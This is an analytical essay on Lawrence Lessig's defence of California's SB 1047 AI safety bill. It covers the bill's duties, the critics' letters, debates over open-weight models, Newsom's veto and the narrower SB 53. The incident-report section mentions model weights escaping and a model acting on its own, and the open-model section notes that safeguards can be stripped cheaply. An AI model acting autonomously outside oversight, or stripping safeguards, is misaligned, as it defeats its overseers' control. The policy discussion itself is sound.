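# Lawrence Lessig's 2024 defence of California's AI safety bill SB 1047, and how it held up

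## What Lessig argued and what the bill required

On 30 August 2024, Harvard Law School professor Lawrence Lessig defended California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in an opinion essay in *The Nation*, an American political magazine. State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced the bill, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, that February. It dealt with the few largest and most expensive AI models, which some researchers and some of the companies building them thought might soon help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The State Assembly had passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August, leaving the decision to Governor Gavin Newsom. He had until 30 September to decide, according to *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024), and he vetoed the bill on 29 September.

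In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lessig (2024) wrote that SB 1047 does "one small but incredibly important thing": it makes developers of the most advanced models adopt and follow safety protocols, to reduce the risk that somebody steals a model or deploys it in a way that causes catastrophic harm. He thought this was the right kind of regulation because companies would write their own protocols and the law would hold them to those, without officials dictating technical procedures.

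### Lessig's part in the AI debate

Lessig founded Creative Commons, the organisation behind a widely used set of free copyright licences, and TIME described him as a founding figure of internet law. He had spent much of his career promoting open sharing, which is somewhat relevant because opponents of SB 1047 often complained that it would hurt open-source AI.

Lessig came to the AI debate through whistleblowers. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, had refused, though he expected this to cost him about $1.7 million. Lessig offered him free legal help, and Kokotajlo passed Lessig's name to others. By mid-June Lessig was representing 15 former OpenAI employees. He told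 Gazetteer SF that he was looking at every way to secure their freedom to speak, "including legislation, or litigation".

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who go public after other channels have failed. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protection covers people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them broke no law. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, Lessig represented the group without charge.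 He compared a right to warn with fire alarms in schools.

SB 1047 would have closed part of that gap. The Markup (2024) reported that its whistleblower provisions grew after an Assembly committee's recommendation in June, shortly after the employees' letter. Lessig was therefore arguing for a bill that would have served the cause of people he had represented. He had no fee at stake, but he was an advocate as well as a scholar. His essay in *The Nation* cites whistleblowers as evidence without mentioning his work for former OpenAI employees. In April 2025, Goldman (2025) reported, he filed a brief for 12 former OpenAI employees who accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. He also joined Hinton, Bengio and colleagues in an open letter backing SB 813, a later California AI bill.

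On 7 August, three weeks before the essay, Lessig endorsed SB 1047 in a letter to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. He wrote it with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both hold the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard textbook on AI. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". It pointed out that developers would not need a licence, or any agency's permission to train or deploy a model, that they would assess their own risks, and that they would not be strictly liable (liable regardless of fault) even after a catastrophe.

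Wiener amended the bill eight days later. Calvin summarised the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. The amendments replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against disaster with a duty of "reasonable care", dropped a planned new regulator called the Frontier Model Division, and limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. Some amendments made the bill stricter, such as binding rules for auditors. On balance, though, the text Lessig defended on 30 August was weaker than the one he had called the bare minimum.

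### The final bill, step by step

The enrolled text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version the California Legislature sent to the governor, placed duties on developers of "covered models". Until 2027, a model counted as covered only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Training is the computation that sets a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine what it produces.

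Fine-tuning, which means further adjusting those weights with new data, could also make someone a developer. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would create a new covered model and take on the duties for it. In his magazine article, Lessig gave only the dollar figures and noted that he was simplifying. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would reset the operation counts by regulation, while the dollar figures would change only with inflation. In June 2024 Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told TIME that no existing system would qualify.

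Developers also had duties towards derivatives of their models, which included exact copies, copies modified without fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. Read literally, the clause on fine-tuned copies covers only those whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million but used no more than the threshold number of computing operations. Cheaper fine-tunes by hobbyists and small firms would then be neither covered models nor derivatives. This may be a drafting error, because developers still had to test for the risks of later modification, including fine-tuning.

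The duties served to prevent "critical harm", meaning any of these outcomes if a covered model or derivative caused or "materially enabled" it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it
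- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

Lessig's summary leaves out the catch-all at the end. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

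Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by skilled and well-funded attackers, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm and when it would shut the model down. It also had to state its requirements in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance. The developer then had to follow the protocol, put senior staff in charge of it, review it every year and publish a redacted copy. California's attorney general could ask for the full text, but nobody in government had to approve it. Developers also had to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

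Before release, the developer also had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill prohibited developers from releasing a covered model or derivative, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

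Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. Calvin explained it as the care a reasonable person would have taken in that situation, so a developer did not have to guarantee that nothing would go wrong. A court would consider the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those for comparably powerful models. No single factor was decisive, but a company's position could weaken if its competitors improved their protocols.

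Full shutdown, which opponents called a "kill switch", meant stopping the training of a covered model and stopping every copy and derivative under the developer's control. Before training began, a developer had to be able to do this promptly. A developer carrying out a shutdown had to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. The limit to copies and derivatives under the developer's control mattered most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The original developer did not have to be able to stop a copy that a stranger was running on their own machines. Operators of large computing clusters also had a shutdown duty, and had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Lessig's essay does not mention the cluster rules.

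Several mechanisms would have let outsiders check on developers:

- From 1 January 2026 each developer had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.
- A chief technology officer, or somebody more senior, had to sign a statement of compliance for the attorney general within 30 days of a model's first release and annually after that.
- Developers had 72 hours to report an AI safety incident to the attorney general. The term covered events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request.

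Employees could take concerns to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, and developers could not stop them by contract or retaliate against them. The protection applied if an employee had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the employer had broken no law and even if it was too small to count as a covered model. It extended to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who had complained. These provisions came close to what the Right to Warn group had wanted, but they did not protect disclosures to the press or the public, which the group had asked for as a last resort.

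Enforcement lay mainly with the attorney general. A violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, could bring a civil penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, and could ask a court for an injunction without waiting for harm.

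A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the rules from 2026. The governor would have appointed five members, including someone from the open-source community, someone from industry and an expert in AI safety. The legislature's leaders would have chosen the other four. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Government Operations Agency would have had to issue updated operation counts, binding audit requirements and guidance on preventing critical harm, none of which could take effect without the board's approval.

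### Lessig's five claims

The essay makes five claims, though it doesn't separate them. A reader can check some against the text of the bill, while others depend on how companies and governments behave.

1. The bill was modest. Lessig reasoned that it reached very few companies, concerned only enormous harms, and left the content of the protocols to the developers, all of whom would say that they had such protocols already. He also cited Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and one of the companies the bill would have regulated, as having concluded that the benefits outweighed the costs. The analysis he seems to have meant, a letter to Newsom of 21 August, is more guarded. Anthropic (2024) wrote that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs and that it was not certain of this. It still objected to injunctions before any harm, to short deadlines for incident reports and to whistleblower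 protections that it considered open to abuse.

2. The critics had misread the bill. Lessig's one-word reply to the charge that it would stifle innovation and end open-source AI was "Malarkey". He spent most of the essay on objections from California Democrats in Congress, whom House Science Committee Democrats (2024) and Roll Call (2024) show to have been led by Representative Zoe Lofgren. On his reading, developers had to consider outside guidance, not obey it. They owed the same reasonable care as any other industry, and they needed a shutdown capability much as an electrical grid needs circuit breakers.

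3. The opposition showed the power of money. Lessig started from a puzzle: the leading AI executives all acknowledged the risks, and yet a bill about those risks had met "an extraordinary lobbying effort". He named OpenAI, Google and Meta among the opponents. Since he thought the arguments against the bill were bad, he looked for the explanation in the ordinary influence of money on American politics, a theme he had long pursued as co-founder of the reform group Change Congress. The bill's failure, he wrote, would be another sign that the country could no longer deal with even its gravest threats. He gave no lobbying figures, so the claim rests on the contrast between what executives said about risk and what their companies did about the bill.

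4. Without a law, safety is optional. If companies already had safety protocols, why require them? Lessig answered that people within the industry called the existing guidelines inadequate, and that whistleblowers had shown some companies to be ignoring their own protocols. Audits and whistleblower protection would turn a promise into an obligation, and he took that to be what the companies were resisting. Anthropic partly agreed from inside the industry: some developers had adopted no protocol at all, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about the one it had.

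5. California was a needed backstop. Donald Trump, then a candidate for president, had promised to remove the federal protections that the Biden administration had introduced, which Lessig already considered minimal. Losing them would be "catastrophic", he wrote, and SB 1047 could not replace them but would leave something standing. Bengio and colleagues had made a related case on 7 August, when they argued that a gridlocked Congress and a Supreme Court decision weakening federal agencies left the states with an indispensable part to play. To TIME Lessig added a practical reason for California in particular, which was that so many of the leading AI companies had their base there.

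## Lessig's answers to the critics, checked against the bill

Members of Congress wrote at least three letters about the bill, to three different people, but Lessig treated their objections as if they came from one letter to Senator Wiener. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August in her own name only. On 15 August she and seven colleagues wrote to Newsom and asked him to veto the bill. Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the State Assembly about the amended bill.

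The sentence Lessig quotes about NIST guidance appears word for word in the 7 August letter, which House Science Committee Democrats published. His next quotation, about "extreme misuse scenarios", isn't in that letter but matches the letter to Newsom, as quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). So he either combined the two letters or used the later one and named the wrong recipient. The second is more likely, because *Setting the Record Straight*, which Gandhi wrote for the bill's co-sponsor Encode Justice in reply to the eight members who wrote to Newsom, rebuts the same NIST claim.

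The letters' dates matter more than their recipient, because Lofgren and her colleagues wrote both before an Assembly committee amended the bill on 15 August, while Lessig judged them against the final text. He did not answer the 19 August letter, whose writers had seen the amendments and still opposed the bill.

### What the August amendments removed

Besides lowering the standard of care, scrapping the planned regulator and narrowing the penalties, Wiener's amendments removed several provisions that opponents had campaigned against. The best known was the requirement that developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The start-up investor Y Combinator had used it to promote the idea that programmers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) pointed out that perjury in California means wilfully stating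 something known to be false, so an honest mistake would never have qualified.

Calvin listed other changes:

- Wiener added the permanent $10 million threshold for fine-tuning.
- The bill no longer named full shutdown or deletion among the remedies a court could order.
- Developers had to record their specific tests before release, where the earlier text had wanted them before training.
- A developer would answer for somebody else's attack only if its model had materially helped the attacker.

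Wiener also added the duty to publish redacted protocols and audit reports, which Lofgren and Eshoo welcomed.

Brookings thought that the amendment limiting penalties to actual or imminent harm significantly weakened the bill. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, published a coalition letter complaining that the amendments did not address most of the core concerns, starting with "untenable liability risks". Anthropic placed the amended bill halfway between its own proposal and the original. These assessments are compatible, because the amendments reduced the penalties and the bureaucracy but kept the duty the industry feared most. Developers still had to take reasonable care that their models and derivatives did not enable a critical harm.

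### Guidance, present harms and missing evidence

Lofgren objected that the bill forced companies to follow NIST guidance that did not yet exist. Lessig replied that they only had to consider the guidance, and that NIST had begun to supply it. He was right on both counts. The California Legislature passed a text with the words "shall consider", and NIST had issued a detailed draft on the misuse of powerful models in July. Wiener (2024) had told Lofgren about the draft on 11 August, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*.

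Lessig did not address Lofgren's better point. A developer's liability would depend partly on how well it had tested its model, but no standard tests could establish with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm. Anthropic agreed that the field looked more like research than settled practice, but drew the opposite conclusion, because companies judged on the quality of procedures they write themselves have a reason to invest in better tests. Official rules would also have had more force in one place than Lessig's summary suggests. The state's Government Operations Agency could set binding rules for auditors, who would check all of a developer's safety duties, including reasonable care. Anthropic did not expect this to cause trouble, but found the wording ambiguous enough to worry about.

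The members also complained that the bill targeted hypothetical existential risks and ignored present ones such as deepfakes, misinformation and discrimination. Lessig compared this to voting down a wildfire bill because it does nothing about floods. The analogy holds, because Wiener had already told Lofgren that some 30 AI bills were still moving through the legislature, several of them on these subjects, and that California usually votes on such measures one by one, whereas Congress bundles them. Newsom later signed 17, according to Roll Call. The objection would have some force if SB 1047 had used up political effort that the other bills needed. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* finds this argument weak, since many opponents of SB 1047 were praising those other bills.

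Lessig's answer to the objection about evidence was weaker. Lofgren had written that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or weapons arising from advanced models. Lessig replied that nobody claimed such harm had happened, that the point was to prevent it, and that the same could be said of bioengineering. He also said, correctly, that the bill was mainly concerned with practical harm, such as cyberattacks, and not human extinction.

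But the lack of past disasters was only part of Lofgren's case. She cited a study of open models led by the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, and she and Eshoo later argued that federal control of the physical tools needed to make biological weapons was the better defence against them. Anyone answering that argument has to show that models add to the danger. Wiener tried to, citing biosecurity experts and the developers' own warnings, and Anthropic expected the potential for serious misuse within perhaps one to three years. Lessig's only evidence was that AI companies said they believed in the risk. He also asked when members of Congress had become experts in AI. That was unfair, because the committee had scientists on its staff and, by Lofgren and Eshoo's count, had held fifteen hearings since 2019 in which AI risk was a major focus.

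The bill's exclusion for publicly available information partly met the objection, because the state would have had to show that the model made a difference.

Lessig left out one of the members' main economic arguments. Khanna, Lofgren and the others warned of "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Wiener pointed out that the duties applied to any company doing business in the state, so companies could not avoid them by moving their headquarters. His reply does not address the risk that companies would withhold models, for which Lofgren had a recent precedent in Meta's decision to keep an advanced model out of Europe because of the rules there.

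### Who pays when a stranger misuses the model

The members wrote that the bill would make the original developer of a model liable when someone else misused it. Lessig called this "wrong" and said a developer would be liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

This is a correct reading of the bill, but it understates the disagreement. Misuse by strangers was one of the main risks that developers had to take care to prevent. Anthropic, whose analysis Lessig recommended, listed among the bill's main benefits that developers might "share responsibility for foreseeable downstream risks". The members were wrong to suggest that liability would be automatic, but it could reach the original developer, as they said.

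Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing power to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, then publishes the weights. In 2026 a stranger fine-tunes the model for $2 million and uses it to attack infrastructure, causing $600 million of damage.

The stranger has no duties under SB 1047, because $2 million is far below the fine-tuning threshold, though other laws still apply to the attack. The company trained a covered model, so before release it had to write and follow a safety protocol, test the model, and take reasonable care over safeguards. Its testing had to deal with later modification, which the bill defines to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. It had no duty to shut down the stranger's copy. To win a civil penalty, California's attorney general would have to prove four things:

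1. The damage was a critical harm. The sum is large enough, but the model must have carried out the cyberattack or given precise instructions for it, and the target must be infrastructure whose loss would be debilitating for the state. Help with writing a few deceptive emails would probably not be enough.
2. The company's model caused or "materially enabled" the harm. The bill does not define the phrase. On Calvin's account, the claim fails if the attacker could have managed just as easily without the model.
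3. The company broke one of its duties. Perhaps it never tested whether cheap fine-tuning would remove the safeguards, or it found that this was so and released the weights anyway.
4. That breach caused the damage. Missing the deadline for an audit would not do.

If the company had tested seriously and had good grounds for thinking the release safe, it could owe nothing under the bill despite the $600 million. If it lost, the penalty would be at most $15 million for a first violation, a tenth of the computing cost, and $45 million for a repeat violation. The attorney general could also seek monetary and punitive damages, which the bill did not cap. The law professor Peter Salib, in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), describes the bill's penalties as unlikely to ruin anyone. He is right about the fines but leaves out the damages. Victims could still bring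 ordinary negligence claims, and the company could not have used its licence terms to pass liability for a violation on to whoever downloaded the weights, since the bill made such clauses void.

Now suppose the fine-tuning cost $12 million. Gandhi, who supported the bill, wrote that above $10 million responsibility passes from the original developer to the fine-tuner. Wiener said in *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024) that a heavily fine-tuned model "becomes effectively someone else's model". Under the enrolled text, however, the fine-tuner must also use at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Zvi Mowshowitz noticed this condition in *Guide to SB 1047*, but most summaries give only the dollar figure.

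| The stranger's fine-tuning | The stranger's duties | Status of the new version | The original company's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | None under SB 1047 | Read literally, not a derivative | Must take care over its own model, including how others might modify it |
| $12 million, fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations | None under SB 1047 | Derivative | Must take care over the new version too |
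| $12 million, at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Those of a developer | New covered model | Main responsibility moves to the stranger, but the company may still have enabled the harm |

The middle row is more likely to apply to the $12 million case. The bill's training thresholds of $100 million and 10^26 operations imply a price at which $12 million buys only 1.2 × 10^25 operations. At that price, the stranger would have to spend $30 million to become a developer. So spending more on fine-tuning could tie the original company more firmly to the result, the opposite of what supporters said. Even in the last row, the bill does not expressly release the company. The company's protocol had to address the possibility that somebody would use its model to create another covered model that enabled a critical harm.

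### The "kill switch"

The members predicted that kill switches would wreck the businesses growing up around open models, because no entrepreneur would build on a model its developer could switch off at any time. Lessig gave several answers, some stronger than others. He said the bill required no kill switch, only that developers be able to shut down their own software. That is mostly a dispute about wording, and even Brookings used the term "kill switch" when defending the bill. He also said the bill required developers to have this ability, not to use it, and asked whether the members would want a runaway model left running.

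Lessig's good answer, which settles the point for the final bill, is that the duty covered only models "controlled by" the developer, not published copies in other people's hands.

Lofgren's objection was stronger when she wrote it, however. According to Brookings, a June amendment had limited the shutdown duty to derivatives that the developer controlled, but the text still referred to "a covered model" without that limit, which seemed to include published models. Only the final amendments fixed this. Wiener had assured Lofgren on 11 August that the bill was already clear on this point. Lessig did not mention that the wording he relied on was new.

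Lessig's comparison with circuit breakers works for models that a company runs on its own servers, but not for open-weight models, because on his own reading the bill required no breaker in the copies other people run. He also argued that built-in breakers would make open models more attractive to businesses by protecting those businesses from liability for runaway harm. That argument conflicts with his reading of the bill, because a duty that covers only the developer's own copies gives no such protection to businesses using other copies.

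### Did the bill restrict open models?

The members cited a federal report advising the government not to restrict access to open-weight models for the time being. Lessig made a minor mistake in calling it a NIST report. It came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, as Lofgren's 7 August letter correctly says, and the letter adds that the agency wanted the government to keep monitoring the risks. Lessig made a more serious error when he wrote that the bill did nothing to "restrict access" to models and only made developers adopt protocols. The bill also banned unreasonably risky releases, which restricted access, and for an open-weight model the ban could mean that nobody outside the company would ever get the weights.

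The more popular versions of the open-source complaint were weak. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which develops Firefox, told Roll Call that a developer who had done the proper safety tests could still be liable for what someone else did with the model. Under a reasonable-care standard, proper testing would have been a large part of the defence. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned of a "death knell" for academic AI, and CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, repeated the warning. But universities would rarely have come near the spending thresholds. They could have suffered only indirectly, if companies stopped publishing models for them to study.

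That indirect effect is the serious objection, and two critics explained it well just after the veto on a podcast by the legal publication Lawfare, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, said that on his reading the bill "basically banned open source". He meant later generations of models capable of doing real harm, and he admitted that his liking for open source might bias him. Dean Ball, a policy researcher then at George Mason University, corrected him on the kill switch, which no longer applied to published models, but agreed with much of the rest. Ball could not see how anyone could lawfully publish the weights of models far more capable than those of 2024. He said nobody knew what reasonable care meant for such a model, or what "materially enabled" meant.

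They argue that a company that publishes its model's weights can no longer watch how people use the model, block dangerous requests or withdraw it if something goes wrong, as a company that keeps its weights private can. Brookings reported that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a model can help with a catastrophic attack and its safeguards can be removed that cheaply, the only reasonable precaution may be not to publish it. On this argument, a duty that is modest for a company with private weights could amount to a ban on publishing them.

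Defenders had two replies. Brookings conceded that open release would become harder wherever a jury found it careless, but noted that developers already owed reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, so the bill added less than it seemed to. Salib, answering Ball and Rozenshtein in 2025, argued that complaints about vague terms apply to every law, and that a flexible standard suits a field where nobody yet knows the best precautions. Both replies are sound, but neither removes the burden on open release. The bill also went beyond negligence law by letting the attorney general ask a court to block a release before anyone was hurt.

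Lessig could have defended that result openly, but in *The Nation* he told readers that the bill restricted nothing. He asked which other industry may sell a product that creates unreasonable risks of catastrophe, and that question implies that some models should stay unpublished. He may have believed this, since Wiener said in August 2024 that Lessig, though an advocate of open source, had raised concerns about Meta releasing its model worldwide.

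### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic's letter supports Lessig's word "modest", at least where companies like Anthropic are concerned. The company called the compliance burden feasible, thought the bill would largely spare smaller firms, and said its earlier fears that it would harm innovation had greatly diminished. Anthropic saw "very little downside" in making companies adopt a protocol and tell the truth about it.

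Anthropic's support also came with conditions. It thought the burdens would probably be manageable if California enforced the law judiciously, and it urged the state not to use the bill for unrelated goals. It also blamed the bill's supporters for part of the opposition, because they had been slow to deal with unnecessary burdens. Lessig mentioned none of this. Anthropic was also a convenient company for Lessig to cite, because it kept its own model weights private and so had little to lose from the part of the bill that worried open-weight developers most.

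## The veto and the narrower law that followed

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave the State Senate four reasons for refusing to sign the bill:

1. Size is a poor proxy for danger. The bill selected models by their cost and computing power, whatever risk they actually posed. Smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, or more so.
2. Rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" about a fast-moving technology.
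3. The bill ignored how people use a system. It took no account of high-risk settings, critical decisions or sensitive data, and it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them.
4. Regulation should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities are developing. Newsom pointed to work under way at the federal AI Safety Institute and to his own agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure.

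Newsom also conceded that Wiener was right that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. He wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and wanted clear and severe consequences for bad actors. He accepted that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing, which is close to Lessig's case for a state backstop. Zvi Mowshowitz found the sentence about protocols hard to reconcile with a veto, since the bill's main function was to require them.

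Much of Lessig's essay dealt with the shutdown duty, liability for misuse by strangers, and open models, none of which Newsom mentioned. Of Newsom's objections, only his call for evidence overlapped with one that Lessig had tried to answer. Newsom thought it a defect that the bill reached so few companies, whereas Lessig thought it a virtue.

Newsom had a point about size, because the bill's cost test would have exempted a dangerous model that was cheap to train. But that is a reason to extend the bill, and the veto left large models outside its rules too. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which published an account of the fight based on anonymous supporters of the bill, claimed that nobody opposed it for exempting small models. This is an exaggeration, since three trade groups, including CalChamber, later said they had raised this objection to SB 1047, in a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee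 on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

The complaint about use fits a bill on hiring software or medical decisions better than this one. Somebody who wants help with a biological weapon could get it in an ordinary chat that involves no sensitive data. As for evidence, the bill already relied on the federal work that Newsom praised. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) required the state's guidance and its rules for auditors to be consistent with whatever the AI Safety Institute and NIST issued.

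### Did money decide the veto?

While the bill was still on Newsom's desk, Lessig blamed the opposition to it on the power of money. Others later explained the veto the same way. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), for example, attributed it to a "tech industry pressure campaign".

More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill, including AI companies, investors and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* reports that opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a legislative tally. But the sums on record are smaller and harder to interpret than Lessig's essay suggests.

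Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on state lobbying over SB 1047 and dozens of other policies from January to June 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*. Google then spent a record $10.7 million from July to September, but CalMatters (2024) linked most of it to a fight over bills that would have made large platforms pay for journalism. Google gave $7 million to CCIA and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association, and both ran advertisements against the journalism bills. That left about $950,000 for everything else on a list of more than 30 bills. Meta spent nearly $366,000 that quarter.

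Google's filing doesn't break down spending by bill, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it spent on SB 1047. Wiener told CalMatters that Google's work against his bill at the Capitol was "not a tidal wave of activity" and that the company was much more active online.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ran the loudest campaign against the bill. According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, it hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* identifies the adviser as Jason Kinney. Both pieces are partisan in favour of the bill. Fortune (2024) called the firm's campaign a "winning crusade". In the same article, Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later admitted that as a venture capitalist "clearly I've got a bias". The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that industry insiders lobbied the governor's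 office heavily while Newsom was deciding.

Newsom had older ties to the industry too. The Los Angeles Times reported that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to his campaign against a recall. One of them, the investor Ron Conway, apparently lobbied against SB 1047, according to Astral Codex Ten. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, is godfather to Newsom's oldest child.

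Opposition from senior Democrats made the case against the bill more respectable. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, called it "ill informed", and Lofgren and her colleagues had asked for a veto. These appeals were less independent than they looked. According to Lovely, Pelosi cited the House members and an article by Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up had Andreessen Horowitz as an investor. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the House members in its letter. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI mainly argued for leaving regulation to the federal government to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

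The bill's supporters also had some influence. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, endorsed it, and Anthropic had sent its guarded letter. More than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic backed it, many of them contradicting their employers. More than a hundred Hollywood figures signed a letter of support. Astral Codex Ten cites a poll, with wording both sides had agreed on, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25.

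This evidence shows that much of the industry opposed SB 1047 and had access to the governor. Showing that its money decided the veto would require more, such as evidence that Newsom changed his mind after a particular donation or meeting, or that he consistently sided with the bigger spender. His record that year was mixed. He joined a deal that replaced the journalism bills and cost Google much less than they would have, but he also signed a law restricting addictive social media feeds for children, which a trade group that included Meta and Google had opposed. The legislature faced many of the same lobbyists and still passed SB 1047, by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate.

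Days before the veto, Newsom said that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was". If he meant it, access mattered, and money helps to buy access. But he had admired the technology industry since he was mayor of San Francisco, and his state depended on it. Todd O'Boyle of the trade group Chamber of Progress told the Los Angeles Times that a healthy technology sector was critical to paying for California's social safety net. A governor who believes that will hesitate to burden the industry even if no lobbyist calls. The state's dependence on the industry's money probably explains much of the veto, and it is harder to remedy than the lobbying Lessig complained about.

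### From the veto to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state design better rules. Li co-led what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Supporters of SB 1047 disliked the choice of Li, who had campaigned against the bill.

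The group's final report, published in June 2025, was friendlier to regulation than they had feared. Anthropic summed up its approach as "trust but verify". The report advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with earlier technology such as search engines. It recommended that developers disclose their risks and precautions, and compared secrecy about them with the tobacco industry's concealment of what it knew about cancer. It also recommended mandatory reporting of serious incidents for developers and voluntary reporting for users. It stressed independent evaluation, and suggested protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law.

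Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and used it to carry out some of these recommendations. He and his colleagues then narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the late changes removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, took contractors out of the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue at which a company would face the full set of duties from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the result, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

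The figures for SB 53 below come from the enacted text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and some expensive fine-tunes | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
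| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and no release at unreasonable risk | None; large developers must publish and follow their own safety framework |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to stop models and derivatives they control | None |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None; large developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
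| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
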